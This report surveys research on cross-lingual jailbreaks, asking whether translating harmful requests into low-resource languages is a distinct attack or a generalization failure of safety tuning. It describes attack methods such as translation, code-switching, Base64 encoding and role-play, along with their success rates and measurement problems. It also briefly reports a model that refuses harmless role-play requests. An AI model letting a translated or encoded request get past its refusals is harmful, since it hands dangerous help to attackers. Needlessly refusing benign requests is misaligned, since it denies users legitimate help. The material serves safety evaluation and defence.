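# Are cross-lingual jailbreaks a distinct attack class or a case of safety tuning failing under distribution shift?

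## What is a cross-lingual jailbreak, and what is in dispute?

Developers train large language models to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. In a cross-lingual jailbreak, the attacker translates all or part of the request into another language.

Yong, Menghini and Bach give a mild example in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They used AdvBench, a public list of 520 instructions that a safe model should refuse. One asks for a tool to get around government censorship and surveillance. They translated it into Zulu with Google Translate, gave the Zulu to OpenAI's GPT-4 and translated the reply back into English. GPT-4 gave harmless, easily found advice to use a virtual private network, a common service that hides which websites a person visits. The paper does not include GPT-4's reply to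 the same request in English, but GPT-4 refused about 99% of the English list, so it very probably refused this one too. The example is dated. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that translating a single prompt mostly fails against the newer commercial models they tried.

### Where the languages come from, and where the refusals come from

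A model acquires its abilities in stages. In pretraining, the developer trains it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, repeatedly adjusting it to predict what comes next. If the text includes some Zulu, the model can learn to read and write some Zulu as it gets better at predicting those sentences, even though nobody set out to teach it the language. Marx and Dunaiski put Zulu at only 0.0011% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and a main source of pretraining text. Whether GPT-4 learned its Zulu this way is an open question, since OpenAI has not disclosed the training data.

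A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably refuse requests. Safety tuning is the later training that teaches it to refuse harmful ones. Developers can train the model to imitate examples of good answers, including refusals, or they can use preference feedback. In preference feedback, people or another model compare answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Testers then look for prompts that still produce harmful answers, which is called red-teaming, and the developer can train on those prompts as well.

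Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety tuning, so a model comes out of it with many abilities that safety tuning never touches. Multilingual ability is an obvious example. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that models gain it in pretraining and that the later safety stage does not properly regulate it. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) still describes safety training as concentrated in the dominant languages. The division is a matter of degree, though, and a modern model may well have seen refusals in a dozen languages. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) note in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that the developers of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 stress both wide language support and rigorous safety training.

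Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. The Zulu request can differ from the safety-tuning data in this way without differing from the pretraining data, since the model has seen enough Zulu to understand the question but may have seen no refusals in Zulu. Wei and colleagues call this kind of safety failure mismatched generalization.

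### What the studies count

Researchers sort languages by resource level, meaning roughly how much text is available for training, but they don't all do it the same way. Deng and colleagues go by share of Common Crawl, counting a language as high-resource above 1%, medium between 0.1% and 1%, and low below 0.1%. Yong and colleagues use an older six-class scale that also considers how much labelled data (text annotated for training) a language has. Bengali is low-resource for Deng and colleagues but mid-resource for Yong and colleagues. Hindi is high-resource for Yong and colleagues but "mid-low" in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a test set that covers 18 languages. A claim about "low-resource languages" can therefore cover different languages from one paper to the next. The term is also a poor guide to how many people are affected, since Bengali alone has some 285 million native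 speakers.

Studies usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get either a non-refusing answer or a harmful one, depending on the study. Wei and colleagues start with a prompt P that asks for something the developers trained the model to avoid. The attacker submits an altered version, P′, such as a translation. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P and fails if the model refuses. Any other response is classed as unclear.

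Yong and colleagues use the same three outcomes but define success more strictly: the answer must encourage the harm or offer at least one step towards it. Ifebi and colleagues discard incoherent replies and then count every reply that an automatic classifier does not mark as a refusal. Suppose a model responds to a Guaraní prompt by only translating it into English. Yong and colleagues would label that outcome unclear, but a count of non-refusals would normally include it as a successful attack, although the attacker has learned nothing. Researchers can mostly ignore this problem in English-only studies, but it is harder to ignore across languages because a model that is weak in a language will misread requests and go off topic more often.

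Both Yong et al. and Deng et al. also report a combined rate, which counts an attack as successful if it works in any of several languages. This rate can never be lower than the rate for the best single language, and is usually higher. It is a reasonable measure of how often a patient attacker would succeed, but a poor one of what a Zulu speaker would encounter in everyday use.

### Two readings of the same failure

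Nobody disputes that models have refused requests in English and answered the same requests in other languages, but researchers disagree about what kind of failure this is.

One position, which can be called the separate-threat view, is that safety across languages needs its own tests and defences. *All Languages Matter* (2023) accepts that some safety learned in English carries over, but still concludes that developers must build protections directly in other languages. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) calls language-specific test sets a fundamental requirement, and Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, want safety tests to account for language. These demands reflect doubt about the field's default assumption that safety learned in a well-resourced language will generalize to others. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues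 (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, describe that assumption as largely untested.

The view also has a technical side. Ifebi and colleagues test several types of attack separately: plain translation, code-switching (mixing languages within one text), transliteration (writing a language in a script other than its own) and "translationese" (text that has been back and forth through a translation program). If each breaks refusals in a different way, a tester who checks only plain translations will miss the others.

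Another argument that cross-lingual jailbreaks are a separate threat starts from harms that differ by region. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, test models in 12 Indic languages with prompts about caste, religion and other locally charged subjects, and argue for safety training grounded in regional harms. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, cite a model that told users in Hausa that toxic local products were safe. These failures are serious, but they are weak evidence that translating a request is a special kind of attack, because a cross-lingual jailbreak starts from a request that the model refuses in English. A question about a product sold only in northern Nigeria may have no English version that the model refuses. A model that gets it wrong has failed to recognize a harm, which is a good reason to build a Hausa test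 set.

The rival view, the generalization view, is that the language gap is one result of safety tuning that generalizes too narrowly. Wei and colleagues list translation among many ways to obscure a request, along with Morse code, Pig Latin and replacing a sensitive word with a synonym. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) takes the evidence from translated prompts to suggest that safety training often depends on English wording instead of general meaning. If so, training on one language after another would leave the underlying problem in place. A model trained to refuse harmful requests in Zulu may still comply when they come in another unfamiliar form. Wei and colleagues instead call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

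This view also has a weakness, because almost any input that makes a model fail can be described afterwards as unlike the training data. Unless the theory predicts in which languages safety tuning will fail, and how badly, "distribution shift" risks naming the failure without explaining it.

Many researchers hold parts of both views. Yong and colleagues write of a "language attack vector" and, in the same discussion, classify the failure as mismatched generalization. Ifebi and colleagues test four attack types and also refer to "multilingual distribution shift". The two views can be compatible, because a failure can share its origin with others and still deserve separate treatment. The question therefore can't be answered until someone defines what would count as a separate class.

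### Three tests

An attack class is a group of attacks treated as one kind because they share a technique, a cause, a remedy or a type of attacker. Technique doesn't help answer the question here, because all cross-lingual jailbreaks change the language of the request and so form a class by definition, as do all jailbreaks written in rhyme. The three tests below, which are original to this report, cover cause, remedy and type of attacker instead.

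The cause test is whether refusals fail in Zulu for the same reason they fail on ciphers, strange formats or odd English phrasing. Success rates alone cannot settle this, because two different faults can produce the same rate. A model might detect that a Zulu request is harmful but fail to refuse it, or it might process the Zulu well enough to answer without ever detecting the harm. Telling these faults apart requires evidence from inside the model and a comparison with inputs that are unusual in some other way. A shared cause would support the generalization view.

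The remedy test is whether a fix for one failure also works for the other, in either direction. Refusal training on varied English might protect against attacks in Zulu, and refusal training in Zulu might help against ciphers. Two failures with the same cause may still need different fixes. If only training on Zulu data fixes the failures in Zulu, then language is a separate problem for practical purposes, whatever its cause.

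The threat test concerns who causes the failure, how much effort it takes and what they intend. Deng and colleagues distinguish an intentional scenario, in which a malicious user picks a language because the model is weak in it, from an unintentional one, in which people write in their own language and get past the safeguards without trying. The unintentional scenario can arise with Bengali, which people use every day, but not with Morse code, which nobody uses by accident. Wei and colleagues describe a jailbreak attack as an attempt to obtain a forbidden answer by altering the prompt, so the unintentional scenario would not count as an attack under their definition.

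The same test applies to cost. In 2023 Google charged two US cents to translate 1,000 characters, and Yong and colleagues counted 77 low-resource languages that its service covered. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model and no skill in writing jailbreak prompts. Low cost doesn't distinguish this attack if other jailbreaks are as cheap and easy.

The tests may give conflicting answers. Cross-lingual jailbreaks could have the same cause as other jailbreaks but differ in who triggers them. The right classification would then depend partly on what it is used for. Someone who trains models will care most about cause and remedy, while someone who plans for misuse, or is responsible for the safety of Bengali speakers, will care more about the threat.

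### Why the label matters

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 new safety examples. On the separate-threat view, the developer should buy examples in the languages where refusals are weakest, preferably written by native speakers. On the generalization view, the developer should buy examples that are as varied as possible in every respect, and leave some languages out of training to test whether the model learns to refuse in them anyway. Both strategies exist in practice. Lemofouet and colleagues distinguish methods that build better data in the target language from methods that alter the training objective so that safety learned in one language carries over to others.

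The dispute also affects how much testing a model needs. Ifebi and colleagues took 385 harmful prompts, wrote a harmless twin for each and put all of them through four kinds of manipulation in 18 languages. This produced 55,440 prompts, and a nineteenth language would add another 3,080. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, which tests models in the 24 official languages of the European Union, proposes making assessments of multilingual vulnerabilities mandatory. If language is a separate threat with several forms, testers need to repeat their tests in each language to know whether a model is safe. If it is one of many ways to expose safety tuning's failure under distribution shift, they could sample a few distant languages alongside a few ciphers and odd formats, and use the remaining effort for other tests.

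Either mistake can harm users. A developer who wrongly assumes that safety tuning carries over to other languages may leave speakers of those languages unprotected, and will not find out if the tests are in English. A developer who makes the opposite mistake wastes money on refusal data for languages that did not need it, and may leave their speakers with a model that is no safer and less useful, because safety tuning can make answers to innocent questions worse. Yoon and colleagues measure this "safety cost" in each language. They give a model harmless questions that look sensitive, and count how often a judge finds the answer more helpful when it comes from a copy of the model with its refusals disabled.

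## How much weaker are refusals outside English?

Two studies from 2023 made cross-lingual jailbreaks widely known. Both tested models that OpenAI has long since replaced, so their numbers are out of date. Later papers still use those numbers as a baseline and sometimes misread what the studies counted.

### The 2023 measurements

Yong and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 520 AdvBench requests in English and twelve other languages, and human annotators labelled each reply as harmful, a refusal or unclear. The table shows the results for all four low-resource languages in the study and for three others.

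| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guaraní | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| At least one of these four | 79.0% | – | – |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The headline figure of 79% counts an attack as successful if a request worked in any of the four low-resource languages. The rate for each language alone was much lower, averaging 35%.

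In its unclear replies, GPT-4 sometimes repeated a phrase, explained what a computer virus is without helping to spread one, took a request for a "script" to be about the theatre, or just translated the question into English. In Hmong, two replies in three were unclear and fewer than one in twenty was a refusal. Excluding the unclear replies, 86% of replies in Hmong were harmful, compared with 76% in Zulu. Refusals were therefore weaker in Hmong, although an attacker would still have got more harmful replies in Zulu because fewer replies there were unclear.

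Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages, three at each resource level. They sent the translated prompts alone in the unintentional scenario and added a popular English jailbreak instruction from the web in the intentional one.

In the unintentional scenario, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of English prompts, 4.3% of prompts in high-resource languages and 14.9% of prompts in low-resource languages. GPT-4's rates were 1.0%, 3.6% and 10.2%. These results are the source of the claim that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource languages such as Chinese and Italian. The gap between low-resource languages and English is much wider, about 24-fold for ChatGPT and 11-fold for GPT-4, but those ratios are based on only two unsafe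 English answers from ChatGPT and three from GPT-4.

Bengali also accounts for much of ChatGPT's low-resource average. The rate in Bengali was 28.3%, so Swahili and Javanese must have averaged about 8.3%, less than the 11.3% for the medium-resource languages. GPT-4's results follow resource level more closely. Even without Bengali, its low-resource average is about 8.9%, compared with 4.1% for the medium-resource languages.

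Adding the English jailbreak instruction raised ChatGPT's unsafe rate to 72% on English prompts and 81% on prompts in other languages, and GPT-4's to 28% and 41%. Most of the increase came from the instruction. Translation added 9 percentage points for ChatGPT and 12 for GPT-4, and the rates no longer varied much with the language's resource level. Deng and colleagues suggest that the malicious instruction affects the model's decision much more than the language does.

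Much of the difference between the two papers' headline figures for GPT-4 seems to come from the choice of languages. Deng and colleagues found a rate of 23% when they combined their three low-resource languages in the unintentional scenario, while Yong and colleagues found 79% for their four languages. Both tested the same version of GPT-4, but with different prompts, translators and languages. In Bengali, which both studies tested, the rates were 12.7% and 13.3%, though this agreement may be partly luck because the prompts differed.

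A third study from that year, *All Languages Matter*, tested four models with a larger set of prompts called XSafety and found all four less safe outside English. At the end of 2023, it seemed settled that models were less safe in other languages, but the size of the gap was still unclear.

### Newer models

Marx and Dunaiski found that translating a single prompt now mostly fails. They tested seven commercial models, mostly small or fast versions from 2024 and early 2025, in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model gave harmful answers least often in English. Across all the models, the difference between languages was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but with only 47 prompts the study could easily have missed a modest gap.

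Marx and Dunaiski present this as a steep fall from 2023, when, they write, Deng and colleagues measured a harmful response rate of 83% for ChatGPT in Swahili. That figure must come from the scenario with an added jailbreak instruction, because the rate for plain translated prompts was far lower. With plain prompts, ChatGPT's rates for the three low-resource languages averaged 14.9%, which makes a total of about 45%. Subtracting Bengali's 28.3% leaves at most 16.5% for Swahili. On plain prompts, then, the Swahili rate went from at most 16.5% for ChatGPT to 13.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and under 10% for the other six models. That is still an improvement for most of the models, but much smaller than a fall from 83%.

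*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar comparison. It put 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, in English and five other languages. An automatic judge found no unsafe answers in English and 35 among the 375 in the other languages, or 9.3%. The paper compares this 9.3% with the 79% from GPT-4 and attributes the difference to two more years of multilingual safety training. But 9.3% is an average over languages, and the comparable 2023 figure is the 35% average for the four low-resource languages. Even that comparison mixes different models and different languages. The result for Llama alone is more useful, because the difference between English and the other languages is unlikely to be chance.

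*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) also found that Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer unsafe prompts outside English. It refused 97.5% in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, and the drop was significant in nine of eleven languages. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts at much the same rate in every language, but outside English it refused more of the harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, between 13.0% and 23.7% compared with 6.4% in English. A test that counts only harmful answers would not detect this change, even though Qwen had also become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

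*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) attributes the near-zero attack success rate of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B to the model refusing broadly, including in English. A low attack success rate in Zulu or Basque could therefore mean either that a model recognizes harmful requests in that language or that it also refuses many harmless ones. Testing harmless requests in the same language is needed to tell which.

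Larger models from 2026 do better on the available tests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark updated as models change, compares 670 English prompts with a set of 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 score a perfect 1.00 on both sets. The other twelve models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the four-language set than on the English set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell furthest, by 0.12, while two DeepSeek models improved by 0.03. These differences slightly understate the gap because English makes up a quarter of the larger set. Gemini's score on the other three languages alone must be about 0.16 below its English score. A perfect score in these four languages also doesn't show how a model performs in others.

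*The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (Welo Data, 2025) covers ten models and over 210,000 outputs in English and 78 low-resource languages. Welo Data sells multilingual evaluation to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding a problem. The study found unsafe answers up to 25 percentage points more common in low-resource languages than in English. The gap was 20 to 25 points for the worst group of models, 6 to 9 for another, and less than 6 for the last, because those models were already unsafe in English. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families, which include many African languages, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Word order made no meaningful difference.

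In a statement from Welo Data (2026), the company's head of research, Fernando Migone, concludes that translation has become a "jailbreak vector". His argument relies on counting how many harmful prompts that models refused in English get an unsafe answer after translation. That is the right count for assessing translation as an attack, but it can only show where translation weakens refusals. It excludes any request that a model answers in English but refuses in Swahili.

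### Models that fail more often in English

Such cases are common in some models. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent all of MultiJail ten times to each of 61 model configurations and collected 1.9 million replies. A configuration is one model at one setting for how random its answers are. The configurations cover 16 models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Most are small or fast models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.2 graded the replies, and the researchers counted a reply as safe if it refused and gave at most general, non-actionable information.

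A raw failure rate mixes several things together. The model may be careless in every language, the prompt may be hard to recognize as harmful, or something may go wrong when the two meet in Bengali. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues borrow item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized exams. Each model configuration is a candidate, each prompt is a question, and a safe reply is a right answer. The probability of a safe reply is

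P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Inside the square brackets, the formula subtracts difficulty from ability. On the ability side, θ is the model's overall safety and δ is how much safer or less safe that model is in this language than in English. On the difficulty side, β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is the difficulty that the language adds for every model and every prompt, and τ is any further difficulty specific to this prompt in this language. The multiplier α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

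As an invented example, take a model with θ = 1 and a prompt with β = 0 and α = 1. In English the bracket is 1, and the model replies safely 73% of the time. Suppose the model has no particular weakness in Swahili (δ = 0), but the language adds a difficulty of 0.5. The bracket falls to 0.5 and the rate to 62%. If this prompt is also unusually hard in Swahili, with τ = 1.5, the bracket falls to −1 and the rate to 27%. A plain success rate would show the drop from 73% to 27%, but not that most of it is specific to this prompt.

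The data alone don't determine how to divide difficulty between γ and τ, because raising one and lowering the other gives the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose 40 prompts whose behaviour changes least between languages and hold their τ close to zero. These anchors fix the scale for the rest. The choice is a rule of thumb, as the researchers acknowledge, so individual τ values are less reliable than the general pattern.

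Before fitting the formula, the researchers checked whether a single number could describe each model's safety, and found that it could, fairly well. In MultiJail, the strongest pattern of variation between models was 7.4 times as large as the next, so a model that refuses one kind of harm tends to refuse the others. In XSafety, the ratio was only 3.3, just above the cut-off of 3 they had set. They read these results as a sign that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. That may be right, but a developer who spends more on safety will probably improve several kinds of refusal at once, which would produce the same correlation even if the mechanisms were separate.

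GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from the 2023 studies. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed more often in English than in any other language. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so the 22 are not independent cases. When the researchers kept only one configuration per model, six of 16 failed most often in English.

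The reversal matters most for Grok, whose configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. In the versions that answer without reasoning first, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's reversal matters much less in practice because its configurations failed on only about 3% of all prompts. Grok's high English rate is also enough to make English the least safe language in the pooled data, so looking only at the average would be badly misleading.

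Incomprehension doesn't look like the main reason Grok seemed safer in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, check Grok's replies for signs of incomprehension, and it found them in 2.2% of the replies in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. After they removed those replies, the failure rate was 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali. The check could have missed some misunderstandings because it treated any engagement with the content as understanding, and a model can engage with a question that it has half misread. But the researchers also read 300 prompts and replies from configurations with this reversal, and saw detailed compliance in English alongside short refusals in the low-resource languages.

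Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test on XSafety, which has different prompts and mostly different languages. Again 22 configurations did worst in English, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out of the group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. The researchers take this as evidence that the effect is not limited to Grok or to one set of prompts. The change in the group equally suggests that the reversal is not a fixed trait of a model. The second test was also noisier because it ran each prompt only once.

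The reversal does not fit a simple rule that refusals weaken outside English, and nobody has yet explained it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently. If so, Grok's permissiveness in English might come partly from training that didn't fully carry over to Bengali. This is speculation, but it would fit the generalization view, because permissiveness would be failing to transfer just as refusals do elsewhere.

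In their last test, they left out one language completely, fitted the formula to the others, and used it to predict the results for the missing language. Given one safe and one unsafe reply, the formula assigned the safe one a higher probability of being safe 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model and the request therefore account for a large part of the outcome, even without any data on how models behave in that language.

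### The gap depends on the request

Translation weakens refusals more for some kinds of harmful request than for others. In *Lost in Translation*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds using a test set they built called CompositeHarm. Half of its 280 prompts are adversarial (they hide a harmful request behind role-play or indirect phrasing), and the other half describe harmful situations more plainly. The researchers machine-translated all of them into five Indian languages, had students who spoke those languages correct the results, and tested three small to mid-sized open models.

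Attack success averaged 4.7% in English, 6.1% in Hindi, 10.2% in Assamese, 10.4% in Marathi, 21.1% in Kannada and 22.0% in Gujarati. Rates varied widely between models. Llama-3-8B passed 45% in Kannada and Gujarati, while gpt-oss-20B hardly ever gave a harmful answer. Shukla and colleagues report that success rose more steeply outside English for adversarial prompts than for plain ones. They infer that safety training depends more on the form of English sentences than on their meaning.

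This would be good evidence for the generalization view if it held up, but it is thin. The paper describes the difference without giving separate figures for the two kinds of prompt. It also says that the plain prompts led to few refusals or harmful answers and mostly drew confused or off-topic replies. Since harmful answers to these prompts were rare in every language, their rate had little room to rise.

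Zhang and colleagues used the 1.9 million replies to estimate τ, the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language. Many of the prompts with the largest τ were about theft and weapons, while the average τ was lower for discrimination. They connect this with earlier work showing that language models match abstract concepts across languages better than physical ones. But type of harm and language together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. Most of the variation came from differences between individual prompts, so knowing that a request is about weapons does little to predict whether a model will refuse it in Swahili.

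The studies also disagree on the topics where refusals weaken most outside English. Zhang and colleagues rank self-harm near the bottom, but Welo Data puts it among the categories that weaken most sharply. Part of the disagreement may arise because self-harm was one of the best-protected categories in English in Welo Data's test, and a very low failure rate can multiply four- or fivefold with a modest absolute rise.

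### Errors in translation and scoring

Translation errors can push the results in either direction. Some remove the harm from a request. Native speakers who checked MultiJail for Zhang and colleagues found that a request about hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming one up in Bengali, and that a request about selling drugs to children had become one about medicine. More than half of the replies to the Bengali car question counted as unsafe, and the question has one of the highest τ values in the study. At least part of this apparently severe weakness in Bengali comes from the change in the question's meaning.

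The speakers rated 945 translated prompts and found noticeable problems in 11% of them, although Deng and colleagues had used human translators and a second round of checks. Errors at this rate explain only about 1% of the variation in τ, so they do not account for the language gap as a whole. They mainly produce a few extreme cases, which matter more in a study with 47 prompts than in one with thousands.

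Bad translation can also make an attack fail. When Marx and Dunaiski spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation, the average success rate was 73% in English but only 46% in Xhosa and 49% in Zulu, where the models also produced more gibberish. Native speakers then corrected the opening prompts and carried on the conversations themselves, and the rates rose to 58% and 62%. The researchers conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. However, human testers also raised the English rate to 88%, with no translation to correct, so some of the gain in Xhosa and Zulu must have come from having a person adapt to the model's replies.

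Garbled answers cause larger distortions in measured success rates. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored the same replies to requests in low-resource languages by several methods. A search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, a purpose-trained classifier gave 62.7%, and a third scorer gave 2.7%. Translation ranked as the best of eight attacks under the first two methods and the worst under the third. The paper explains much of the discrepancy by examining 50 replies from Vicuna, an older open model, that the classifier had selected. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English.

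The same replies count as good behaviour in a study that treats everything harmless as safe. *MSTS* (2025) tested MiniCPM-2.6, a model that takes images as well as text, and separately counted replies that were safe only because the model had misunderstood the prompt. These accidentally safe replies made up 5.0% of replies in English and 47.8% on average in ten other languages. The unsafe rate rose only from 3.0% to 7.5%, so on its own it makes the model look far more reliable outside English than it is.

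Poor comprehension can make a model appear safer outside English. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o Mini's attack success rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while that of Aya 101, an open multilingual model, fell by 35 percentage points. Aya's drop reflected poor comprehension rather than greater safety, since its comprehension score in Yoruba was only 0.28. Llama-3.1-8B also appeared safer in Yoruba, by 23 points, and the paper gives the same explanation. Yet *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* found Llama-3.1-8B less safe in Yoruba than in English. The model's English failure rate was zero in that study and at least 23% in the first, so the two must have used very different prompts or standards, and neither result alone establishes how safe the model is for Yoruba speakers.

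Shukla and colleagues argue that garbled, evasive replies are safety failures in their own right and are more common outside English. One model, for example, answered a Kannada request about phishing with a remark on the silk and sandalwood of Karnataka, the state where people speak Kannada. Their figures don't support the claim that such replies are more common outside English. Refusals and harmful answers together make up 44% of replies in both English and Gujarati, which leaves 56% unclassified in each. It is still reasonable to call the Kannada reply a failure, since the model gave no sign of having recognized the request as harmful.

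Almost all the large studies use one language model to judge another's responses, and the judge's reliability can also vary with language. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with over 6,000 prompts in ten languages. Automated judges differed materially from human experts in several of the languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of training text, so a judge's errors don't necessarily depend on how much training text a language has.

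Zhang and colleagues tested their judge more thoroughly than most, and its overall agreement with two human graders was 93% and 97%. But the graders checked only 30 replies per language, and they relied on Google Translate outside Chinese, Thai and Bengali. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, GPT-4o-mini's measured failure rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, an increase about as large as DeepSeek's entire failure rate. Switching judges also seems likely to change the gaps between languages, because three automated judges agreed with one another less in Javanese than in English (0.66 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

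## What does the distribution-shift explanation claim?

The explanation comes from Wei and colleagues, who asked why jailbreaks still worked on models with extensive safety training. They proposed two ways the training fails, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and classified translation under mismatched generalization.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attack through competing objectives sets these aims against each other, for instance by adding harmless-looking style rules that leave little room for a refusal. Wei and colleagues found that one set of such rules got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 25% of prompts and that reversing the rules brought the rate down to zero, showing that their content matters. The prompt can be in ordinary English, so it need not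 be unfamiliar to the model.

Mismatched generalization depends on unfamiliarity. Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods, but none was a plain translation, so their claim about languages is an inference from results on other ways of disguising a request.

Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data using 64 ordinary characters. A request in Base64 looks like a random string to a human. The researchers tried it on 32 harmful prompts adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, and labelled the replies by hand. The table shows the share of prompts to which each of two models from early 2023 gave an on-topic harmful answer.

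| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Request and answer both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Most successful role-play attack on GPT-4 | 75% | 0% |
| Strongest combined attack on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave harmful answers to only 3% of the Base64 prompts. It was no better at refusing, since 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it was more capable. Wei and colleagues expected this pattern to continue. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, but they thought a successor might.

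Base64, the researchers' best-known case of mismatched generalization, may be partly a case of competing objectives. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to three of 32 prompts, compared with one for the plain requests. Most of the effect appeared only when the attacker also asked for the answer in Base64. The researchers suggest that what the model has already written affects whether it goes on to refuse, which is also how some competing-objectives attacks work. Translation has the same ambiguity, because a model that receives a request in Zulu will often reply in Zulu, so both the request and any refusal are in an unfamiliar form.

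There is evidence that Anthropic specifically trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and role-play attacks that worked on GPT-4 mostly failed on it. (Wei and colleagues write that all of them scored zero, although their results show 9% for one.) But the training did not stop Base64 or the combined attacks. It also made Claude too cautious, so that it refused even a harmless request phrased as role-play.

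Wei and colleagues conclude from this that developers cannot fix the problem by patching one attack at a time or by making models larger. Each new ability gives attackers another way to write a request, which safety training may not cover. Separate filters have the same weakness, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 will not detect a harmful request written in it. Wei and colleagues therefore call for safety-capability parity.

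The weak point in this argument is that Wei and colleagues could not see the safety data, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not published. They inferred that Base64 was probably absent from it because Base64 is such an unusual input, and they acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect. The inference is much safer for Base64 than for Italian or Bengali. Earlier work by the developers had claimed that safety training generalizes across languages, and Wei and colleagues took the Base64 result as a reason for caution about how far it does.

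### A bound on the damage

Machine-learning theory offers a more exact version of the claim. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied what happens when someone trains a classifier on one kind of input and uses it on another, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. To apply their result here, treat the model's choice between refusing and answering as a classifier h that sorts requests into harmful and harmless. English is the source S, where the developer has labelled examples. Yoruba is the target T, where the developer has none. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the result is

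ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the model's error rate in Yoruba, and ε_S(h) is its error rate in English. Both rates count harmless requests the model refuses and harmful ones it answers. The developer can measure the English rate and reduce it with further training.

The distance d(S, T) depends on what English examples leave undecided. Suppose the model could have learned either of two refusal rules, which disagree on 2% of English requests and 40% of Yoruba ones. English training gives the model little reason to prefer either rule, although the choice matters a great deal in Yoruba. Half the distance is the largest gap between the two languages' disagreement rates for any pair of rules the model could have learned. If this pair has the largest gap, half the distance is 38 percentage points.

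The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule could achieve on the two languages. If the model understands Yoruba too poorly to tell a harmful request from a harmless one, λ is large, and no amount of English training will produce a rule that works in both.

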